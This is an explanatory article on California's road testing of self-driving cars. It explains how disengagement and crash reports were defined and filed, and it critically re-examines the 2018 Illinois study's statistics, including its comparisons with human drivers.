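# Road tests of autonomous vehicles and what disengagement and crash data show

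## How self-driving cars are tested on public roads and what a disengagement is

An autonomous vehicle (AV), or self-driving car, has an automated driving system that can do the whole driving task, at least under set conditions. Companies test these vehicles in simulation and on closed courses, and then on public roads among ordinary traffic, at first with a trained person in the driver's seat. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has licensed this road testing since 2014. Companies with a permit had to report crashes to the DMV and, once a year, disengagements, the legal term for occasions when the technology failed or the person at the wheel had to take over.

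Researchers have used the reports to study how well the vehicles handle faults and unexpected events, and the public has used them to judge safety. Whether the reports are suitable for either purpose depends a good deal on how the state defined a disengagement and who applied that definition.

### The parts of an automated driving system

Manufacturers have not disclosed how they build their systems, so *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) describes a general design pieced together from technical documentation. The sensors are cameras, radar, sonar, GPS and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A recognition system, also called perception, uses the sensor data to identify objects around the vehicle and track how the scene is changing. A planner and controller then works out the next movement from the vehicle's speed and position and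 the output of the recognition system. Finally, a component called the follower signals the actuators, which work the steering, throttle and brakes, to move the vehicle along the planned path.

These steps repeat in a loop because each movement of the car changes what the sensors detect next. An error in one step affects the steps that follow. If perception misses a car ahead, the planner will plan for an empty lane, even if it is working correctly.

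The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the rules the state adopted in April 2026, uses the term "dynamic driving task" for the whole job of driving. The term covers steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. It doesn't cover choosing a destination or a departure time.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human must constantly watch the road, even if the car steers and brakes for itself. At Level 3, the system also monitors the road, but a person must be ready to take over when the system alerts them. A Level 4 system doesn't need a person on standby because it can bring the vehicle to a safe stop on its own, but it still works only under certain conditions. Level 5 has no such restriction. The U.S. Department of Transportation,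 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024), uses the term "automated driving system" only for Levels 3 to 5, as California does.

A system's operational design domain is the engineering term for the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which a company designs it to work. A regulator can also restrict where a finished system drives. Late in 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, from the state's freeways after its cars had driven through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

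A car under test can be hard to place on the SAE scale. Banerjee and colleagues treated all the cars in their data as Level 3, because each had a human on board as a fallback. California's rules instead classify a car by its design, so a car that its maker intends to run without a driver counts as an autonomous vehicle even while a test driver sits in it.

### The test driver and the safe stop

The test driver is the trained person in a test vehicle who watches the system and takes over when needed. California defined the role in its first testing rules, which Autoblog printed in full in *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014). The driver had to sit in the driver's seat, either driving or actively monitoring, and had to know the technology's limits. Applicants needed three years with a license, no conviction for drunk or drugged driving in the previous ten years, and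 no at-fault crash on their record that had injured anyone. The company had to train them, including practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

These requirements matter when judging a vehicle's resilience, which is the ability of the whole system, including any human backup such as a test driver, to keep operating or fail safely when something goes wrong. If a sensor fails, the car sounds an alert, and the driver takes over without trouble, the system as a whole has kept working despite the failed sensor. A takeover is therefore evidence both that the automation reached a limit and that the backup worked.

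Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016) describes how its test cars alerted drivers to faults. The software ran thousands of checks on itself every second. If it found a problem, such as a broken connection between the main computer and its backup or odd readings from the instruments that track acceleration and position, it alerted the driver with a distinct sound and a visual signal and immediately handed over control. In the cases where Waymo could measure the time, drivers took control in 0.90 seconds on average. But the car can give this alert only if it detects its own fault. If its perception system misses another vehicle, there may be no alert, and the driver has to notice the problem unaided.

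In driverless operation, no human in the vehicle is ready to take over, so the automation itself must reach a minimal risk condition. The California DMV defines this as a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. People elsewhere may still help. A remote assistant can give the vehicle advice or a new goal but does not drive it, while a remote driver steers and brakes from a distance.

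Failing safely depends on where a driverless vehicle stops as well as on whether it stops. If it stops in a live traffic lane and stays there until a person at the scene or a remote driver moves it, California calls the event a vehicle immobilization. The vehicle could block a fire engine even if it has hit nothing.

### From drivered testing to deployment

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means operation as a regular product or service. Testing with a driver began in 2014 and requires a test driver in the seat. In April 2018 the state began allowing driverless testing and deployment. The DMV restricted driverless testing to vehicles at Level 4 or 5 and required a communication link to a remote operator. A company cannot charge passengers during testing. To charge them, it needs a deployment permit, which under the 2018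 rules required it to certify that its vehicles could comply with the rules of the road.

By June 2026, 36 companies held permits for testing with a human driver, six had received permits for driverless testing, and only three had received permits for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). One other company had permission to deploy a Level 3 system, which still needs a human driver.

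For years the state did not require companies to complete a minimum number of test miles before moving to the next phase. Mishra (2026) reported for Reuters that the rules of April 2026 require manufacturers to complete 50,000 test miles in each phase for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones.

Companies also have to test a vehicle under controlled conditions before they take it onto public roads. In 2019, motor clubs urged the California DMV to examine data from simulation and closed courses. The agency replied in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it could not analyze these data because companies did not have to report them. It did require applicants for deployment to submit a summary of their testing. For vehicles still being tested, crash and disengagement reports were the main regular evidence available to the public.

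### The legal definition of a disengagement

The idea of collecting such data came from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator. In 2013 it suggested that states record crashes and cases in which a self-driving vehicle prompts its driver to take control. California's 2014 rule also covered cases in which the driver took control without a prompt.

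The rule defined a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" either when "a failure of the autonomous technology is detected" or when safety requires the test driver to switch the system off and immediately start driving by hand. A later version, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, added driverless vehicles. For them, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

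Two words in this definition leave room for judgment. "Detected" could mean that the software has to find the failure or that it is enough for the driver to notice it. Applying "requires" means judging what would have happened if the driver had not taken over, since nobody observes that.

Researchers also sort disengagements into automatic ones, in which the system gives up control, and manual ones, in which the driver takes over. Banerjee and colleagues regarded manual disengagements as precautions and automatic ones as signs of a design limitation. This division does not match the two legal triggers exactly, because a driver may switch off a system that has already failed.

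Each annual report covered the twelve months from December 1 to November 30 and was due on January 1, although a company's first report could cover a longer period. Under the 2014 rule it had to contain:

- the number of disengagements in each month, with the type of road
- the facts behind them, such as weather, road surface, construction, emergencies or collisions
- whether a disengagement resulted from a planned test of the technology
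- the miles that each vehicle drove in autonomous mode each month
- the time between an alert about a technology failure and the driver's taking control

Companies filled in the planned-test item in ways that made it nearly useless. Waymo wrote in its 2016 report that all its disengagements had happened during planned testing, but almost everything a test car does happens during planned testing. Bosch and GM Cruise, the self-driving arm of General Motors, also reported all of theirs as planned tests. After reading the filings, Banerjee and colleagues concluded that the disengagements had arisen naturally during tests the companies had planned.

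The California DMV then revised the list, giving its reasons in the *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2017). It removed the planned-test item because it did not require reports of planned disengagements, and the takeover time because this was hard to measure when the driver had acted first. It also introduced a common form, which the first two rounds of reports, in January 2016 and January 2017, had lacked.

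The California DMV's *Annual Report of Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement* (2021) had one row for each disengagement. The company entered the date, the vehicle's identification number, the type of road, whether the vehicle could operate without a driver, whether a driver was present, and whether the system, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had initiated the disengagement. The form had standard choices for road type and initiator, but only an open space for the cause. In 2019 the motor clubs had asked for fixed categories of cause so that people could compare companies and follow trends, and the DMV had answered that the form already had the detail they wanted.

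### From a takeover to a line in the report

At 1:25 p.m. on January 4, 2016, a software module froze in a Nissan test car on a dry road in sunny weather. The driver switched off the automated system and continued driving manually. Nissan's entry for the event, which Banerjee and colleagues reprint, reads "Software module froze" and adds that the driver safely disengaged and resumed manual control. The only other details in the entry are the date, time, road type ("City and highway") and weather.

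The entry fits the technology-failure trigger, but its wording indicates that the disengagement was manual. It was one of 29 disengagements that Nissan reported for that period, over 4,099 autonomous miles with three cars. Another, from May 25, 2016, fits the safe-operation trigger because the driver took over when the car "didn't see the lead vehicle". Nothing had frozen in that case, and the software may not have registered a fault.

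The January entry omits which module froze, how fast the car was going and whether the driver got a warning, so readers can't tell how close the car was to danger. The driver may have prevented a crash if the module handled braking in traffic, but the takeover was unnecessary if a backup would have done the module's job, and the entry would have been much the same either way.

Each company decided which takeovers counted as reportable disengagements. Waymo, which described its procedure in unusual detail, said its cars switched in and out of autonomous mode many times a day, producing many thousands of disengagements a year. It told drivers to take control whenever they had any doubt about safety, as well as to make the ride smoother or help traffic flow. After each takeover, the system recorded the circumstances and flagged them for review, and engineers could replay the event in a simulator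 to judge whether it had mattered for safety. The car also often handed control to the driver for reasons that Waymo did not class as failures, such as minor anomalies during calibration.

After this sorting, Waymo reported 124 disengagements over 635,868 autonomous miles. Judging by the rates it gave, about two-thirds were safe-operation cases and the rest were technology failures. Waymo had grounds for not reporting the disengagements it left out, and quoted the DMV's explanation that the definition should keep companies from reporting "each common or routine disengagement".

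Letting companies leave out takeovers they judged routine is reasonable, but it is the weak point of the data. Although a company's representative signed the report, the form had no place for these takeovers, so outsiders could not check which ones the company had left out. Two companies with identical cars and equally careful drivers could honestly have filed very different totals. In February 2026, the California DMV cautioned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

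### What the reports never covered

Even a perfect count of disengagements would have covered only part of the driving. Companies did not have to report tests in other states, on private roads or in simulation. Systems below Level 3 were also exempt, so the reports do not include how often ordinary motorists have to correct a car that steers and brakes under their supervision.

The exemption for deployment had the largest effect as the industry matured. Once a company ran vehicles under a deployment permit, it no longer had to report their disengagements, and these were the vehicles it trusted most. All permit holders logged a little over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers.

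*CA AB3061*, a bill from the California Legislature's 2023–2024 session, would have required companies to report disengagements in deployment as well as in testing, but the state never introduced that requirement. California's rules of April 28, 2026 ended disengagement reports altogether and instead require data on more specific events, such as system failures and vehicle immobilizations.

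## The 2018 University of Illinois study of a million test miles

Companies submitted their first two rounds of disengagement reports to the DMV as scanned documents, and each company chose its own layout. Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign combined these with the crash reports in one database to study the resilience of self-driving cars. They presented the results in June 2018 at a conference on dependable computer systems. They concluded that machine learning caused 64% of disengagements, that test drivers had to stay as alert as ordinary motorists, and that AVs crashed 15 to 4,000 times as often per mile as human drivers.

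The paper's own tables do not support its comparison with human drivers, and the 64% figure covers far fewer disengagements than its wording suggests. Arithmetic errors caused some of these problems, but much of the difficulty came from the underlying reports, which later researchers also had to use.

### What the group counted

Banerjee and colleagues counted 5,328 disengagements and 42 crashes over 1,116,605 autonomous miles, driven by 144 vehicles from 12 manufacturers between September 2014 and November 2016. About 32% of the miles were on city streets and 29% on highways. The rest were on interstates, freeways, suburban roads and rural roads, and in parking lots.

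The totals include Honda, which drove no miles, and Uber, which appears only because of a single crash. The 144 vehicles are the sum of two yearly fleets, 61 and 83, so a car on the road in both years counts twice.

The companies also contributed very unevenly to the data. Waymo drove 1,060,200 miles, 95% of the total, but reported only 464 disengagements, or 9%. Bosch reported 2,067 disengagements in 1,918 miles, and Mercedes-Benz 1,360 in 2,412 miles. A rate per mile for the whole industry is therefore based almost entirely on Waymo's miles, while a percentage of all disengagements probably reflects mostly Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, which together drove less than half a percent of the miles.

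### From a scanned page to a fault tag

The group first ran the scans through Tesseract, a Google program that extracts text from images, and manually converted the pages it could not read. They then put the entries into a common format, leaving gaps where a company had not given the weather, the road type or the driver's reaction time.

Next, the researchers classified the free-text reports by cause. They went through the reports several times, collected telling words and phrases in a "failure dictionary", and checked it by hand. A program then compared each entry with the dictionary and gave it the fault tag with which it shared the most keywords. Entries that matched nothing were tagged "unknown".

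Finally, they sorted the tags into broad categories. "System" covered computing hardware and software, with faults such as overloaded processors, crashed programs and sensors that failed to locate the vehicle in time. "ML/Design" (ML stands for machine learning) covered perception, planning and situations the car was not designed to handle. Nissan's frozen software module counted as a software fault under System, while the Nissan car's failure to detect the vehicle ahead counted as a recognition fault under ML/Design. One Volkswagen entry read "watchdog error". A watchdog is a timer that trips when a computer stops responding. The group tagged the entry as a computer fault, although their own definitions put watchdog errors under a separate tag for hangs and crashes. Both tags belong to System, so the mistake did not affect the category totals.

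The Illinois database seems to be missing a few entries. It has 167 failures in 3,090 miles for Delphi in the second reporting year, while Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* lists 178 in 3,125 miles from the same filings. The database also has one fewer failure for Waymo. These gaps are so small that they hardly affect the findings.

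The tagging is harder to check, because Banerjee and colleagues didn't report how often their keyword voting picked the wrong cause. Sinha, Chand and colleagues (2021), in *Crash and disengagement data of autonomous vehicles on public roads in California*, judged automatic extraction infeasible because some companies filed handwritten reports and some answers needed expert interpretation. Two of them coded the reports separately by hand and disagreed on fewer than 2% of entries.

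### The car as a hierarchy of controllers

The fault categories came from a model of the car built with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson. Analysts use STPA to look for inadequate control, rather than for the broken parts that a conventional failure analysis is meant to find. It represents a system as levels, each of which sends commands to the level below and gets feedback from it. A controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its internal representation of whatever it controls. If that model is wrong or out of date, an accident can happen even if every part works.

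The Illinois model places human drivers at the top, the automated driving system in the middle and the mechanical parts at the bottom. The drivers include those of other cars, whom the AV influences through its brake lights, turn signals and horn. The group traced the control loops between these levels and identified where each could fail, for instance because of corrupted sensor data, a late inference or too little time for the test driver to react.

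They illustrated the most complex loop with two crashes in Mountain View, California. In one, a Waymo car decided to yield to a pedestrian but did not stop, and its test driver took over as a precaution. Because a car ahead was also yielding and another behind was changing lanes, the driver could do little except brake, and the car behind hit the AV. In the other crash, a Waymo car about to turn right stopped, then edged forward to get a view of the cross traffic. The driver behind thought the car was starting its turn, moved forward and hit it.

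Banerjee and colleagues wrote that the other driver was legally to blame in both cases but that the AV bore a significant share of the responsibility. They attributed both failures to perception that did not keep up with events. This is doubtful for the right turn, since a careful human driver also edges forward to see at a corner with a poor view. The reports included no sensor recordings that could settle the matter, and the researchers acknowledged that they relied on manually entered text and limited public information about the designs. STPA is good at showing the ways a failure could have spread through the system, but the filings did not contain the evidence needed to choose among them.

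### The machine-learning share

Banerjee and colleagues attributed about 44% of disengagements to perception, about 20% to planning and control, and 33.6% to the computing system. The 64% they report in the abstract as a share of all disengagements is the sum of the first two figures.

The researchers gave a breakdown by cause for only five companies, however, and they ignored Tesla's because 98% of its entries had no identifiable cause. The other four, Delphi, Nissan, Volkswagen and Waymo, had filed 1,431 disengagements, or 27% of the total. Weighting each company's breakdown by its number of disengagements yields 921 machine-learning cases, or 64%, so the headline figure evidently describes these four companies. Adding Tesla's disengagements to the denominator would lower it to 57%. The headline figure excludes Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, which filed nearly two-thirds of all disengagements.

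The causes of disengagements also differed widely among the four companies. Machine-learning faults accounted for 88% of Delphi's disengagements but 3% of Volkswagen's, while computing faults accounted for 83% of Volkswagen's. Companies that build similar cars would be unlikely to differ this much unless they also logged different things. The paper wrongly states that Waymo, unlike its competitors, reported more system faults than machine-learning faults, but its own table attributes 64% of Waymo's disengagements to machine learning and 36% to system faults.

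The category was also broad. Undetected construction zones, cyclists, emergency vehicles, rain and sun glare all counted as perception faults, on the grounds that the car has to interpret such things from sensor data. Waymo's standard entry "Disengage for a recklessly behaving road user" also counted as a perception fault, although a driver who takes over in that situation may be correcting the car's misjudgment or may simply be cautious. People outside the companies also could not know how much of a given planner was machine learning and how much was ordinary code.

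At Delphi, Nissan and Waymo, most of the logged disengagements involved problems with understanding traffic or choosing a maneuver, and relatively few involved computer crashes. This was useful to reliability engineers because much of their work had been on hardware faults. In their conference slides, Banerjee and colleagues remarked that traditional reliability bugs such as flipped bits seemed less important here.

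### Automatic takeovers and planned tests

The study also sorted disengagements by whether the vehicle or a human started them. The average share started by the vehicle is 48% in the paper, but in the slides 48% is the share started by humans. Neither figure follows from the published breakdown. Five companies distinguished automatic from manual disengagements, and weighting their shares by their counts gives about 58% automatic. The automatic share they reported ranged from close to half at Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Waymo to 98% at Tesla and 100% at Volkswagen.

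This calculation leaves out Bosch and GM Cruise, which labeled all their disengagements planned tests. Together they had 2,351 disengagements, 44% of the database, so it matters how one reads the label. Banerjee and colleagues read it inconsistently. They counted these disengagements as natural, but when Bosch's rate rose from one year to the next, they cited the company's claim that its disengagements came from planned fault injection, in which engineers cause faults on purpose. If that claim was true, Bosch's disengagements should not count toward a failure rate.

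### Reaction times

Some companies reported how long drivers took to assume control after an alert, and the average across those companies was 0.85 seconds. The researchers compared this with an older experiment in which drivers of conventional test vehicles took 0.82 seconds to brake. That experiment also found that people were about 0.27 seconds slower in their own cars, so the researchers used 1.09 seconds as the normal figure for a motorist. Because the times were similar, they concluded that someone supervising an AV must be as alert as someone driving an ordinary car, which is the point of the paper's title.

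The conclusion may well be right, but it does not follow from these numbers, which measure how quickly paid, trained people responded to an alert. How quickly they needed to respond depended on the traffic at that moment, which the reports seldom describe. The paper's better argument concerns what it calls the action window, the time it takes to detect a problem plus the time it takes to react. The reaction times leave out detection, and in both Mountain View crashes the driver had very little time left once the trouble was apparent.

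One Volkswagen entry gave a reaction time of nearly four hours. The researchers suspected a measurement error but could not confirm it. The 0.85-second average cannot include that entry, because four hours spread over all 5,328 disengagements would add 2.7 seconds to the mean. The average also does not independently confirm the 0.83 seconds that Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) found for Google and Mercedes-Benz in *Autonomous Vehicles*, because they used the first round of the same reports.

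The group also found that reaction times lengthened as miles accumulated, and inferred that drivers grow less alert as the system improves. The correlations were statistically significant but weak, at 0.19 for Waymo and 0.11 for Mercedes-Benz. Squaring them shows that miles account for about 4% of the variation in Waymo's reaction times and 1% in Mercedes-Benz's. Complacency among test drivers is a reasonable worry, but these data provide little evidence about it.

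### Whether the cars improved with practice

Most companies' cars had a median rate of 0.01 to 0.1 disengagements per mile, and Waymo's rate was about one-hundredth of its competitors'. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between disengagements per mile and cumulative miles was −0.87 (p = 7 × 10⁻⁵⁶). The researchers took this as a sign that manufacturers were continuously improving their systems.

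A correlation of this kind is partly built in, because miles appear on both sides. If D is the number of disengagements and M the number of miles, then

log(D/M) = log D − log M.

Even if D were unrelated to M, the rate D/M would still fall as miles rose, because M is its denominator. The correlation between log(D/M) and log M would be −s_M / √(s_M² + s_D²), where s_M and s_D are the standard deviations of log M and log D. This equals −0.71 if s_M and s_D are equal, and −0.87 if s_M is 1.8 times s_D. The group compared each car's rate with cumulative miles, so the two sides did not share exactly the same M, and the formula is only a guide to how large the effect can be. The very small p-value rules out chance, but it does not rule out the effect of having miles on both sides of the comparison.

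Pooling the companies adds another difficulty. Waymo had many miles and a low rate, and its rivals had few miles and high rates, which by itself produces a steep downward slope even if no company ever improved. It is safer to follow each company over time, and the paper's yearly totals allow that:

| Company | Disengagements per 1,000 miles, first report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.80 | 0.19 |
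| Nissan | 71 | 7.1 |
| GM Cruise | 473 | 15 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 589 | 499 |
| Delphi | 24 | 54 |
| Bosch | 668 | 1,467 |

Waymo's rate fell to about a quarter of its earlier level and Nissan's to a tenth, while the rates at Delphi and Bosch more than doubled. GM Cruise's rate fell most steeply, although the authors, who fitted lines to cumulative counts, had listed it among the exceptions to the general improvement. Any of these changes could come from better software, but a move to easier or harder roads, or a change in what a company chose to report, could have the same effect. The authors judged that even Waymo was still in a "burn-in" phase, in which a system's early faults continue to appear. By the time of the conference they had seen the reports for 2017, and they said in their slides that the decline had stopped.

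Their treatment of crashes over time is confusing. In the paper they reported a correlation of +0.98 between crashes per mile and miles driven, which would mean the crash rate rose as the cars drove more, yet they suggested it might show companies fixing crash-related problems quickly. In the slides the correlation is strongly negative. Perhaps the paper's figure is for the number of crashes, not crashes per mile. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) reports almost the same correlation, 0.986, between cumulative crashes and cumulative miles. Two running totals that can only go up will nearly always correlate, whatever happens to the crash rate.

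### "15 to 4,000 times worse than human drivers"

For the comparison with human drivers, Banerjee and colleagues needed crashes per mile. The DMV had blacked out vehicle identification numbers in some crash reports, so they could not work out a rate for each car. They used a detour instead:

crashes per mile = disengagements per mile ÷ disengagements per crash.

Dividing disengagements per mile by disengagements per crash gives crashes per mile when both rates come from fleet totals, because the disengagements cancel out. But the authors divided the median of the cars' disengagements per mile by the fleet's total disengagements per crash. The median gives a car that drove a few miles the same weight as one that drove thousands, so the disengagements no longer cancel.

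GM Cruise's median was 0.177 disengagements per mile, about six times its fleet-wide rate of 0.028. Dividing the median by 20 disengagements per crash gave 0.00884 crashes per mile, or one every 113 miles. At that rate, Cruise would have had 89 crashes in the 10,015 miles it drove, but the paper reports 14.

The authors then divided by a human rate of 2 crashes per million miles. The table below compares the published multiples with the results of simply dividing crashes by miles and then by the same human rate. The right-hand column counts only crashes from the period in which the companies drove those miles.

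| Company | Multiple of the human rate, as published | Crashes ÷ miles, from the paper's totals | The same, with crashes to November 2016 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 20.7 | 12 | 10 |
| Delphi | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| Nissan | 15.3 | 90 | 90 |
| GM Cruise | 4,421 | 700 | 50 |

The "15" in the headline is Nissan's figure, and it comes from a misplaced decimal point. The paper reports 3.057 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per mile for Nissan. Dividing that by 2 × 10⁻⁶ gives about 153, but the paper prints 15.285. With the correct figure, the published range would have started at Waymo's 20.7.

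Nissan's rate also depends on a single crash. Favarò and colleagues report that a person was driving the Nissan manually when it ran into the back of another car on Highway 101 in May 2016, although Banerjee and colleagues wrote that all the crashes had happened near intersections on urban streets. Delphi's only crash may also have happened during manual driving. Favarò and colleagues list it that way, but Dixit and colleagues report that the car was in autonomous mode and standing still when another vehicle hit it.

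The crash dates explain the right-hand column, because the mileage ends in November 2016 but the crash count appears to continue for most of another year. Favarò and colleagues' dated list of every crash up to March 2017 has only one Cruise crash and 21 Google crashes by the end of November 2016, while the Illinois database has 14 and 25. In Fortune's *General Motors Just Made a Lot More Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Reuters counted 13 Cruise crashes and three Waymo crashes between January and early October 2017. Adding these to the one Cruise crash and 22 Google crashes before 2017 gives exactly 14 and 25. The single Uber crash is also consistent with the later end date, since Quimby (2017) describes one from August 2017 in *Ford Ranger vs. autonomous Chevy Bolt plus other tales from California's DMV*. Quimby counted 41 reports in all by that October.

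The mismatch makes little difference for Waymo but badly distorts the figure for Cruise, because the company expanded so fast. The 4,421 figure is based on crashes from a year of heavy testing in San Francisco and the few miles Cruise had driven before that year. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, Cruise drove 127,516 miles and had 22 crashes in the 2017 reporting year. That comes to about 173 crashes per million miles, or 86 times the human figure, which is still very high and was the best estimate available for Cruise at that time.

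Banerjee and colleagues also treated every crash in the database as if it had begun with a takeover, writing that 42 of the 5,328 disengagements had led to accidents. Of the 26 crashes that Favarò and colleagues listed, 16 happened in autonomous mode, four happened during ordinary manual driving, and only six happened after a test driver had switched the system off. Disengagements per crash is therefore a ratio of two separate counts and doesn't measure how often a takeover leads to a crash.

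### Every contact against police-reported crashes

Even the corrected multiples compare different kinds of crashes. The human rate comes from NHTSA's *2015 Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2016), which estimates 6,296,000 police-reported crashes over 3,131 billion miles, or 2.01 per million miles. Companies testing in California had to report every crash, however slight. In more than 80% of the crashes in the Illinois data, the two vehicles' speeds differed by less than 10 mph, and none caused a serious injury. The September 2017 crash that Quimby describes is typical. A pickup crept into the back of a stationary Cruise car at a red light, and the police declined to come because nobody was hurt. If a human had been driving the Cruise car, the crash would probably not have been counted in the national statistics.

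Banerjee and colleagues mentioned the mismatch only in a slightly inaccurate footnote, which said the national data covered only highways and freeways. NHTSA describes the data as a nationally representative sample of police-reported crashes, so they leave out minor crashes on all types of road. The national total also counts a collision between two cars once, although the denominator includes the miles of both, which halves the apparent rate per car for two-car crashes.

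Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, raised the same objection to the comparison by Favarò and colleagues, who had used the same human rate and found that AVs crashed about 12 times as often. His review includes figures from *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, a Virginia Tech Transportation Institute study commissioned by Google. It used recordings from instrumented cars to estimate how often ordinary drivers hit something, whether or not they reported it. The human rate, adjusted for age, was 20.2 crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate was 19.8, based on 21 crashes in 1.06 million miles. When minor contacts are counted for both, the AV rate is therefore about the same as the human rate, rather than ten or twelve times as high.

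The Virginia Tech group also tried the opposite correction and removed trivial contacts from Google's record. This gave the cars 3.2 police-reportable crashes per million miles, against an estimated 4.2 for human drivers after adjusting for unreported crashes. But Google's rate was based on only four crashes, and its margin of error ran from 0.4 to 11.4, so the cars could have been much safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. Google's test drivers had also prevented an unknown number of crashes. The comparison removes the evidence that the cars of 2016 were 15 or even 4,000 times worse than human drivers, but it doesn't show that they were as safe.

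More recent comparisons cover cars with no one at the wheel and use the same definition of a crash for these cars and human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities.

### Aircraft and surgical robots

Banerjee and colleagues also compared AVs with two other kinds of semi-autonomous machine, airplanes and surgical robots. They converted crashes per mile into crashes per "mission", meaning one car trip, flight or operation. With a median trip of 10 miles, Waymo's rate was 4.14 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per trip. They used rates of 9.8 accidents per 100,000 departures for airplanes and 1,043 per 100,000 procedures for surgical robots, and concluded that AVs were 4.22 times worse than airplanes and 2.5 times better than surgical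 robots.

Both results are for Waymo alone. By the same method, GM Cruise was 902 times worse than airplanes and 8.5 times worse than surgical robots. Waymo's surgical robot figure has another misplaced decimal point. The table gives Waymo 0.0398 times the robots' rate, which makes it 25 times better.

A larger problem is that the airplane figure, 9.8 accidents per 100,000 departures, implies about 940 airline accidents a year across the paper's 9.6 million annual flights. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Statistical Reports* list 18 accidents among US airlines in 1992. The Flight Safety Foundation gives a rate of 0.311 accidents per 100,000 departures for 2014, about a thirtieth of the paper's. Even Waymo's published figure would be about 130 times worse than the Flight Safety Foundation's rate.

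Even with a better number, the comparison with airlines would be flawed because the two industries count different events as accidents. An airline accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft, while a test car accident in California could be a scraped bumper. Banerjee and colleagues were also wary of the comparison. They pointed out that flights and car trips differ greatly in length, and that if AVs replaced all cars, they would make some 96 billion trips a year, about 10,000 times the number of flights, so even a similar accident rate per trip would mean far more accidents.

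### The authors' own cautions

In the paper's section on threats to validity, the researchers warned that companies could interpret "safe" operation and technology "failure" differently and so underreport disengagements, by an amount nobody could estimate. They noted that miles were not equivalent across companies, because one might test at night or in bad weather while another did not. They conceded that the keyword method might make systematic errors and called for other researchers to repeat the work on other data.

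The researchers said they reported only general trends across the 12 manufacturers to guard against such biases. But one company supplied 95% of the miles and four supplied all the usable causes, so a general trend mostly describes those companies. The section also doesn't address the comparison with human drivers, where the errors were largest and where readers outside engineering were most likely to take the result at face value.

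Banerjee and colleagues recognized that the reports lacked hours of operation, basic data that engineers normally use to judge reliability by the time between failures. They proposed that the DMV collect the miles each vehicle drove between disengagements, and they recommended fault injection to supplement road tests. Arp (2019) reported in *CSL researchers develop platform for scalable testing of autonomous vehicle safety* that by October 2019, researchers at the university had built a platform for testing AV safety on a larger scale.

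## Studies of why test vehicles disengage

Banerjee and colleagues asked other researchers to repeat their work on other data, and several groups have since analyzed the California reports, up to those for 2023. These groups attribute most disengagements to the automated driving system and few to the weather or other people's driving. They disagree about which part of the system fails most often, largely because they classify the companies' descriptions differently. None of them analyzed causes in the reports for 2024 or 2025, so their percentages describe older vehicles.

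### Which reports the researchers counted

Dixit, Chand and Nair had only the first round of reports, which covered 460,097 autonomous miles between September 2014 and November 2015. *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* (Favarò, Eurich and Nader, 2018) added the second round. In their paper on crashes, Favarò and colleagues reported 5,326 disengagements in the group's database, two fewer than the Illinois count. The 2018 study looked at contributory factors as well as triggers. The distinction is useful because rain, for example, can make a failure more likely without triggering it.

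*Exploring the who, what, when, where, and why of automated vehicle disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) extended the analysis to November 2018. It covered 159,840 disengagements, according to the literature review in *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* (Grandhi, Gore and Pulugurtha, 2025).

Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, covered the reports from 2014 to 2020 but kept only 14,282 of them. They excluded reports from Apple and Uber, which repeatedly used the same text, and dropped every description shorter than five words.

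The length rule probably affected Zhang and colleagues' results. Three of the six sample entries they print are too short to pass it: Apple's "Motion planning timed out", Tesla's "Follower Output Invalid" and Volkswagen's "Planner not ready". All three describe technical faults, so the rule removes some companies' reports of such faults and leaves the longer accounts of drivers' decisions.

A company can also report many disengagements from very little driving. In *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, Harris found that nearly all of Tesla's 182 disengagements in 2016 happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly while the company was filming a promotional video.

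The 2023 reports were just as repetitive. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 disengagements, because each company mostly reused its own templates. A study of causes therefore depends heavily on how the researcher interprets these stock sentences.

### How a description becomes a cause

Dixit and colleagues sorted disengagements into system failures, driver-initiated disengagements, road infrastructure, other road users, construction zones and weather. System failures, which included hardware and software, were the most common. The categories can overlap because "driver-initiated" describes who acted, while the others describe the cause. For example, the researchers put failures to detect traffic lights under road infrastructure, but a disengagement in which the driver took over after such a failure could also count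 as driver-initiated.

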